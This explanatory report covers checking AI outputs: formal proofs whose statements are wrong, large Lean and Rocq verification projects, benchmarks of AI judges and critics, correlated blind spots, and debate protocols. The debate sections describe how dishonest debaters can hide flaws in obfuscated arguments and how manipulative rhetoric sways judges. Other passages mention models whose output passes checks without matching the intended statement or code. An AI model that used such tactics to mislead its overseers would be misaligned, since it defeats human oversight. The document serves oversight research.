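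A formal statement can also be provable only because its premise is impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a translation model the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the step into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

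Such errors are common in statements that AI models write. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. People miss these errors too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that asks models to write Lean programs and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Some of the disputed specifications may be defensible readings of a vague description.

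Sometimes the formal statement is correct but differs from the advertised result. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

### How people check a statement

In the safest procedure, a trusted person writes a file containing only the statement to be proved, before anyone has a proof. A program called comparator later checks that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement, with the same definitions throughout. This stops a model from changing the statement without anyone noticing. Comparator can't detect a mistake in the original file, so somebody who knows both Lean and the subject has to read it.

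How long this takes depends on how much of the subject Mathlib already covers. Stating the Riemann hypothesis took one line because the zeta function was already in the library. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math has proved in Lean, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. When Xena's post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

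Reviewers can also test a statement without reading every definition. They can try small cases. A balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3 would have exposed the bank's mistake. They can also check that the premises are possible, which would have caught the translated step about 3ˣ. A proof is also some evidence that the statement is right. Xena considers Axiom's proof the strongest reason to believe that the formal classification is right. The theorem lists every finite simple group, so if someone had defined one of the listed groups incorrectly, the real one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. This argument does not work for a definition that is too loose, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

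Two people can also formalise the same claim separately and try to prove their versions equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found that this comparison stops being informative when the versions capture different but reasonable readings of the claim. Someone then has to decide what the original claim meant. AI reviewers can help, but in a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that models had written for programs.

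### Proofs about 123 software libraries

For software, the formal statement is a specification, a description of what the program must do. Most developers rely instead on tests, which each check the program on one input or a few. Tests are therefore an incomplete specification. For example, a function that sorts a list but also deletes repeated numbers would pass tests on [3, 1, 2] and [9, 4, 7] but fail on [2, 2, 1].

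A proof can cover every input at once. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

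The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into formal claims that the test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, and a fuzzer that tried a million a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10^15 of them. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Claude also found and patched bugs during the work, including some that had gone unnoticed for years.

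The guarantee has several limits.

- It covers only the code that the test programs use, and a library may have functions that none of them call.
- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops or phones use. The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system.
- It doesn't show that the output is right. An image library that turned every picture upside down could satisfy the property perfectly.
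- Claude could not prove the property for every test program that Anthropic tried, so the 123 libraries are not a random sample of software.

The proofs are still a large advance, because memory errors are among the flaws that attackers exploit most. But many serious faults do not cause crashes. A logic bug makes software break an implicit rule about how it should work, for example by letting one customer see another's invoices. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Somebody has to state the rule explicitly before a proof can rule out bugs that break it.

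### Richer properties and their costs

Google researchers did this for part of Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved several security properties of Signal's unmodified code. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read. People do have to trust the specifications and a formal description of how the processor behaves, which together take up about 26,000 lines, far more than the single line for the Riemann hypothesis.

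A specification of that size can contain its own mistakes. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a mistake in a formally specified version of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. Since August 2024, the reference specification had computed a different function from the official US standard. The developers had also set their tools to accept the relevant module without proof, so the mismatch between code and specification went unnoticed. A completed proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong function. Symbolic Software is a public critic of Cryspen, the company responsible, but that limitation of proofs holds whether or not its criticism of the company is right.

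The proof may also be about a model of the program rather than the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude wrote what was essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. The Signal and 123-library projects reduced this risk by proving properties of the compiled programs directly.

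Even when a program has been verified, the software beneath it can contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The error was found by fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library.

Some programs have no specification to verify them against. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that the Python language has no precise written definition, so in practice "Python" means whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. Their AI agents copied parts of CPython into Lean, tested the copies against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved properties of them. This produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But when the manual doesn't cover some odd behaviour,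 someone still has to decide whether it is a bug or just how Python works.

Maintainers of a software project want new code to be readable, to follow the project's conventions and to be easy to change later, as well as to behave correctly. Tests rarely measure these other qualities. The approval-trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment wrote tangled programs with few helper functions, and a maintainer could reasonably refuse such a program even if it passed every test. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish between a benchmark score and acceptance into a real project.

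### Outputs without a formal specification

A proof assistant can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In medicine, business and experimental science, experts more often disagree about whether the premises describe the world correctly, or which conclusion the evidence favours. For example, no set of axioms implies that a particular patient has lupus. A program can check parts of such work, as the table shows, but rarely the part people consult an expert for.

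| Output | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every inference | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software library | Any property that someone has specified | Whether those properties are the ones users need |
| Diagnosis | Dose calculations, known drug interactions | Which disease best explains the symptoms |
| Interpretation of an experiment | The statistical calculations | Whether another explanation fits the data equally well |
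| Business strategy | The arithmetic in the budget | How competitors will react, and which goals matter most |

A program could have confirmed that the Berkeley materials laboratory's calculated diffraction curves fitted most of the measured peaks, but not that the materials were new, because known compounds could explain the same peaks.

Writing out the argument formally can still help by exposing every assumption. A formal version of the laboratory's claim would have had to state that each element had its own positions in the crystal. A crystallographer could have focused on that premise, but a non-specialist would have been no better able to judge it than before. Only an expert, or an AI model that can do an expert's job, can review such a premise.

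## How reliable are AI models at finding other models' errors?

A critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's output and reports them. Some developers use the critic as an AI judge, which gives the verdict without a person reading the output. Others have it point out suspect passages to a person, who then gives the verdict.

A false alarm does more damage when an AI judge makes the final decision, because the judge rejects a correct output and nobody finds out. When a critic only advises a person, a false alarm just wastes some of that person's time, as long as they can tell it is false. They often can, because confirming an error tends to take less knowledge than finding it, as with the overlapping neighbourhoods in one of First Proof's failed solutions. In both cases, errors that the AI misses get through, and a reviewer who is reassured when the critic finds nothing may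 check less carefully.

OpenAI's early critic models were meant to help people find flaws. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries. According to Recchia and colleagues, people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to software with CriticGPT, which was trained to find bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted into model-written code. General-purpose models have since become good enough to act as critics without special training. In the main tests of 2026, researchers mostly gave such models a proof and a set of instructions.

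### Judges that mark too generously

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026) compared seven AI judges with human experts on 272 university-level proof problems from ten subjects. Five models wrote the proofs. Forty-eight people with graduate training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent more than 1,000 hours grading them, and the AI judges graded the same proofs with the same marking guide. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed gaps in the explanation but no errors in the reasoning.

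The table shows three of the judges. The paper gives most of these figures, and the two marked "about" follow from the others.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs approved | Good proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would approve 128 flawed ones and reject 83 good ones. GPT-5.2 Pro was the most reliable judge overall, but experts had rejected about one in six of the proofs it approved. Some of these had only a small error that did not affect the rest of the argument.

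The judges' bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 lower, perhaps because it penalized leaving out routine steps that experts in that subject accept. Lowering all of a judge's scores by the average amount they are too high would therefore make them too low in some subjects and leave them too high in others.

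All seven judges missed one error. It was in a proof about a map φ that preserves addition and multiplication on numbers of the form a + b√5, where a and b are fractions. The proof had to show that φ(q) = q for every fraction q, but it assumed this result in its argument. The expert gave the proof half marks, while Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 gave it full marks.

The claim is true, and the missing argument is short. The map must send 1 to 1, so it sends 2 = 1 + 1 to 2, and similar steps cover the other fractions. A judge that has seen this fact many times could easily accept the step without noticing that the proof never justifies it. If so, a model's knowledge of mathematics can make it harder for the model to check the proof as written.

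Judges also marked proofs down for the wrong reason. In one proof about algorithms, the main step was a false bound. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the proof 0.75, calling its framework correct but the proof unfinished. Finishing the proof would have answered that objection even if the bound were still false.

### Can a smaller model do the checking?

The judges in QEDBench were large models, which are expensive to run on every output. In April 2026, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested whether smaller models were good enough (*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*). They compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on AI-written proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a judge that accepts every proof scores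 50%.

The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 76.6% and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%. Most of the gap between small and large models came from false approvals (which the paper calls false negatives). The smaller models' false approval rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models also gave inconsistent verdicts more often when they judged the same proof three times.

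Naik and colleagues found two common ways that judges approved a flawed proof. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it. Other times it made up the missing justification and carried on, which may also be what happened with the circular proof about φ.

The prompt made a large difference. A strict step-by-step prompt nearly eliminated false approvals for most models, but it also led them to reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by as much as 27.3 points. The researchers then had an AI agent search for better prompts, using 140 flawed proofs. One successful prompt told the judge to repair the proof first and reject it if the repair was more than trivial, so the judge's habit of filling gaps helped it find them. With the strictest prompt, the judge found the right error in 108 of the 140 proofs. With a set of 12 prompts, it found the right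 error in 137 proofs using at least one of them.

Some of these prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs, so requiring a proof to pass every prompt would produce too many false alarms. The final method instead combined 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight were favourable. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

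The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a smaller, more trusted model to check a powerful one. However, another model, GPT-5 Mini, wrote the error descriptions used in the prompt search, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them. Olympiad proofs also rely on a fairly small body of well-known theorems, so better prompts may help less when a proof misuses a specialised theorem, as ChatGPT's proof on random heat flow did.

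### A pipeline for research-level submissions

The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, gave AI judges harder material. A group at the Technion in Israel posted eight number theory questions with unpublished proofs, along with two open conjectures. The challenge received 228 submissions, containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for checking them.

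1. Scripts run or build the supporting code and record whether it works. For Lean code, they also list unproved assumptions.
2. An AI model summarises the written proof and lists its problems. It does the same for the code separately, so that one summary can't influence the other.
3. The model compares the two summaries and lists any conflicts.
4. A judge uses all of this to rate the proof and the code as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

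The researchers tested the pipeline with Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as judges, and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. Each model had roughly the same budget with and without the pipeline.

| | Written proofs, without and with pipeline | Code, without and with pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdict | 66.2%, 63.3% | 54.2%, 63.3% |
| False approvals, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1%, 4.9% | 23.6%, 11.7% |
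| Judge stricter than human | 13.9%, 18.0% | 8.3%, 10.8% |

The pipeline clearly helped with code. Without it, the judges agreed with the reviewers no more often than if they had rated all the code partial. For written proofs, it mainly made the judges stricter, without making them better at telling good proofs from bad. They approved about 8% of the proofs that reviewers had not rated correct, down from 12%, but marked down 35.8% of the correct ones, up from 28.4%. A team that fears false approvals might accept this trade.

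The human verdicts were not fully independent of AI either. The reviewers read summaries by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, paid special attention to the problems listed there, and used OpenAI's Codex to check parts of the solutions. Usually only one person judged each part of a submission. If a reviewer and an AI judge both missed an error, the comparison would count this as agreement.

### Errors in real research papers

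Mathematicians' corrections to their own papers can be used to test how well models find errors, with less reliance on a new panel of graders. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, introduces a test of this kind called MathErrataBench. The test uses early versions of 200 research papers, mainly on numerical analysis, and 717 known issues, most of them identified from changes the authors made in later versions. The list leaves out typos and matters of style. It classes 47 issues as serious because fixing them would require an essentially new proof or a much weaker claim, or because no fix is known.

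Eleven models each read the full papers and listed the problems they found. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. The next best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1%, and the weakest found 21.6%. Even GPT-6 Astra missed at least one known issue in 108 of the 200 papers.

The models had particular trouble with overclaims in the text, finding 35% of them on average, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. One paper, for example, claimed that shrinking a parameter would make a method converge faster than linearly, although its analysis proved only a linear rate for each fixed value. Proof assistants can't catch these overclaims because they check the theorem, not the sentences that describe it.

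MathErrataBench did not penalise models for extra reports, so it doesn't measure how many were false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, or 3,000 in all, and found 555 known issues. The remaining reports may be real errors that the authors never noticed, or they may be mistakes by the model. An author would have to examine them to find out. Most of the known issues are also ones that somebody eventually noticed, and models may do worse on errors that nobody has noticed.

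### How often are the flags right?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times, producing 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared each with a classical human proof and flagged 29 as wrong. Two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, reviewed the flagged proofs and confirmed that 26 were wrong. The study did not measure how many errors the judge missed.

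The three false alarms concerned two propositions about square numbers. The human proof also covered cubes, and the judge counted their omission from the AI's proof as a flaw, although the propositions given to the model did not require them. A judge that treats every difference from a human proof as a gap can therefore raise false alarms.

About 90% of the flags were right, but the judge had been told to accept borderline proofs, which made this easier to achieve. To look for missed errors, the reviewers also checked 18 of the 371 accepted proofs that took a different route from the human one, and found none. With so small a sample, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The reviewers did not check the larger group of proofs that followed the human route. They also read the judge's explanation before ruling on each flag, which may have made them more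 likely to agree.

### Testing weak judges with known flaws

Researchers can also use sandwiching to test a judge weaker than the model it oversees by replacing the non-experts with that judge. They need solutions with known errors, a judge that misses many of them, and a stronger model that misses fewer. Recchia and colleagues designed *FindTheFlaws* for this purpose. It contains annotated solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban.

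Some of the errors arose naturally. In the medical part, GPT-4 answered exam questions, most of them chosen because it got them wrong, and clinicians explained what was wrong with its reasoning. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Other errors were deliberate. For 191 science questions from GPQA, GPT-4 drafted solutions leading to wrong answers, and specialists revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler. The specialists aimed for solutions that would fool a non-expert with time to search the web, and recorded the step containing the first error in each.

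An experiment with this material could have a weak model judge a solution alone, then judge it again after reading a stronger model's critique. The researchers would check whether the model's verdict improves and whether it now names the real flaw. If only the verdict improves, the critique may have persuaded the model without showing it what was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues measured the models' abilities but did not run this experiment. They found that a model can recognise a bad solution without being able to identify what is wrong with it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. When it was also given the correct solution, it matched the experts 79% of the time, so it missed some errors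 only because it lacked the right answer.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained the fault in 40% of these, compared with 26% for human programmers. In medicine, the best model identified 80% of the errors and a single clinician identified 34%, though a panel of clinicians would probably have done better. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. The collection remains useful because an older model can still serve as the weak judge.

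### Shared blind spots

A second critic can catch errors that the first one misses. If two critics each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A third such critic would reduce this to 0.8%.

Now suppose that 15% of errors are invisible to both critics. Each critic still misses 20% overall, so its other misses make up 5% of all errors, or about one in 17 of those that aren't invisible to both. If these other misses are unrelated, they overlap on only 0.3% of all errors, so both critics miss 15.3% in total. A third critic with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the total can't fall below 15%.

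If each critic misses a share m of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). In the example with the blind spot, ρ is about 0.7. Even a correlation of 0.3 would more than double the share that both miss, from 4% to 8.8%.

MathErrataBench shows how much models' misses can overlap. All 11 models missed the same 72 of the 717 issues (10%), while their individual scores imply fewer than one shared miss if the misses had been independent. GPT-6 Astra missed 162 issues, and the other ten models together found only 90 of these. The six open-weight models all missed the same 191 issues, compared with about 33 expected if their misses had been independent.

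This can happen even if the models don't share a misconception, because some errors are harder to find than others. The effect is the same either way for someone who relies on several critics. The overlap was much smaller for serious issues. Of the 72 issues, 57 were minor and only one was serious.

Using critics that work in different ways can reduce the overlap in the errors they miss. In Naik and colleagues' prompt search, the 12 prompts together found 29 more errors than the strictest prompt alone, although the same model did all the judging. Some of the model's misses therefore came from how it approached the proof rather than from a lack of ability. Varying the approach is less likely to help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has learned something false.

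Weaknesses shared by the critic and the model it checks could be more dangerous, since whatever led the model to make a mistake could also lead the critic to accept it. MathErrataBench doesn't measure this overlap, because its errors come from researchers' papers, not a particular model's output.

### Do critics help people?

In OpenAI's work on code review, CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer invented problems. The people seem to have helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, which they could do because they were programmers and could check a reported bug against the code. A non-specialist reading a critique of a proof in metric geometry has no comparable way to tell whether a reported gap is real.

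Google DeepMind has studied two ways to combine human and AI raters. In rater assistance, a person gives the verdict with help from an AI. In hybridisation, the person and the AI work separately, and a rule determines whose verdict to use for each item.

One study tested two ways of combining human and AI judgment to check facts in AI-written answers. The first used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a person's when it was not, which gave better results than relying on either alone. The second gave people an AI assistant, which made them more accurate. However, people relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, as automation bias would predict. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched how often it was right.

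Evidence helps only if the rater can interpret it. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, non-experts were no more accurate than the AI they were checking, even after doing web research.

Hybridisation has a similar limit. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 700 of 1,000 claims and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the other 300. If people are right on 75% of those 300, sending them the uncertain claims produces 890 correct verdicts, compared with 845 from the AI alone. If the claims need an expert and the available people are right on only 55%, the total falls to 830, which is worse than the AI alone. In both cases, the 35 claims that the AI is confident about but gets wrong never reach a person.

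## Can a weaker judge find the truth by hearing two models argue?

When a critic reports a gap in a proof, a non-specialist often can't tell whether the gap is real. In a debate, a second model answers the critic. The two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides who won. In several recent trials, judges became more accurate after hearing a debate. But when the judges were people, the debaters' main advantage over them was having more information, rather than being better at reasoning.

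### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly.

1. The two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which each tries to expose a flaw in what the other has said.
3. The debate ends at a point that the judge can settle, once another statement would no longer change the judge's mind.
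4. The judge chooses a winner. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training reinforces whatever wins.

In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Each debater attacks the other's weakest claim, and one confirmed flaw is enough to win, so nobody has to compare the beaches or the weather. The judge follows a single line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones and rules only on the last disputed point.

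The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every statement, while the opponent only needs to find one that is false. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some kinds of question and not others.

### A debate over a flawed proof

Suppose Alice defends ChatGPT's rejected proof about random heat flow and Bob attacks it, in front of a judge who knows some mathematics but nothing about this field. Bob says the first mistake is at the step labeled the "key point", because the theorem cited there is too weak. Alice answers that the theorem covers every starting profile. Bob quotes the theorem's wording, which is "almost every". Alice replies that the exceptions have probability zero and so can't matter. Bob answers with the example of the marble in two sealed rooms. There, the exceptions include a whole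 room and there are two invariant measures, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

The judge can compare the quotation with the cited paper and follow the marble example without reading the rest of the proof. Because Bob points out the mistake, the judge only has to understand it, whereas First Proof's referee had to know the cited result to notice it.

Irving and colleagues discuss a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The critic must name the first mistake, and so can't switch to another step if the challenged one holds up. The debate continues until it reaches a single inference that the judge can check by its form. For example, someone who has never heard of a free functor can still see that it must be unique if it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor and both the left adjoint and the forgetful functor are unique. Irving and colleagues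 leave open whether people are good at such checks, and whether a debater could use an invalid inference that looks valid.

### What the theory promises

A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution, but not find one, can settle problems in the class NP. Irving and colleagues show that the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

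Counting prime numbers shows how the debate gets this power. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half, and she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits that range and claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the last range, and two rounds later Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only needs to check that her numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Because each round halves the range, a debate about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

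The result depends on several assumptions.

- The debaters play perfectly. In the counting example, Bob must know the true count in every range. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side may need an exponential number of steps.
- The judge gets the last point right. A real judge might reject a true statement that conflicts with an earlier belief.
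- Each step has a definite answer. If a process involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick a series of random events that are each plausible but together almost impossible.
- Training finds the best strategies, or something close enough to them that honesty still wins.

The 2023 paper removed the first assumption for a smaller class of problems, with debates that an honest side can win in a manageable number of steps. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this argument can be far too long to write, even when the model's own route to the answer is short.

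### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the debate about heat flow because he knew where the mistake was. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that honest debaters often could not find the mistake when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

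The product of two enormous primes gives a simple example. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are much harder to find. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the candidates for its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these 1,000 claims is false but can't say which without finding the factor. A judge who picks a range at random will pick a true claim 999 times out of 1,000.

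A debater can argue for a wrong answer by picking a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this particular trick, but the physics arguments did not look suspicious.

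Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out two that had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written down. On the steps at the ends of these arguments, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. A judge who rejected every long argument that the other side doubted would reject many correct ones. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws or would still hold with a few of them.

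This problem is especially likely with outputs that only experts can check. Long experience often gives experts good reason to be 90% sure of something, but they can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. When they try, the argument may be so long and so unlike their own thinking that they could miss an error in it themselves.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make the doubter's job easier by having it only estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

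1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true. He can also say how they depend on one another, for example that exactly one is false.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. Alice splits that sub-claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates those. They repeat this until the last round, when a human judge rules on the remaining claim.

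Alice gains points when Bob's later estimates, or the judge's ruling, differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. Later rounds carry more points, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can still make up her earlier losses.

Suppose Alice gives ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true but that one of them must be false, so her whole argument fails. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If the judge rules on it directly, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She could gain on average only if she knew better than Bob which sub-claim is false. The paper proves that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only somewhat more computing power can keep her average gain from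 such challenges close to zero.

However, this also lets Bob defeat a correct argument by raising small doubts about many of its sub-claims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims add up to a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If a conclusion depends on ten sub-claims all being true, ρ is 10, because even if each has only a 10% chance of being false, it can be certain that one of them is.

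The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 200 of 300 studies find it effective, at least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. The doubt about each favourable study would have to reach 25% before the conclusion could fail completely, so ρ is 4, despite the large number of studies. Mathematical proofs are usually much less stable, since one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for the rest.

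If the only correct argument Alice knows is unstable, she loses. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones, which is the safer error but makes the protocol less useful. It also gives the right incentives only on average, so a single debate can still end with the wrong verdict. Training would require many debates unless ρ is small and the argument has few levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, a useful signal could take about 1,000 debates. A version from July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The results are about idealised debaters, and tests with language models remain for future work.

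### Recent trials with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no documents to consult, argued for opposing statements in three turns each of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

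The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, whether or not it is right, and replies to the judge's questions. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several judges, majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
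| Several judges, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but a single judge still did only a little better than a coin toss. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The rise within the debate group is better evidence that debate helped. Voting gave the highest accuracy, while discussion among the judges added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made only about 28% of the judgments.

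In an earlier trial, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer were much less likely to abandon it after a debate than after a consultancy.

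Debate does not protect judges from rhetoric. In a study with 369 judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, right or wrong.

### Debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing. Results from AI judges may therefore not apply to people, or even to other AI judges.

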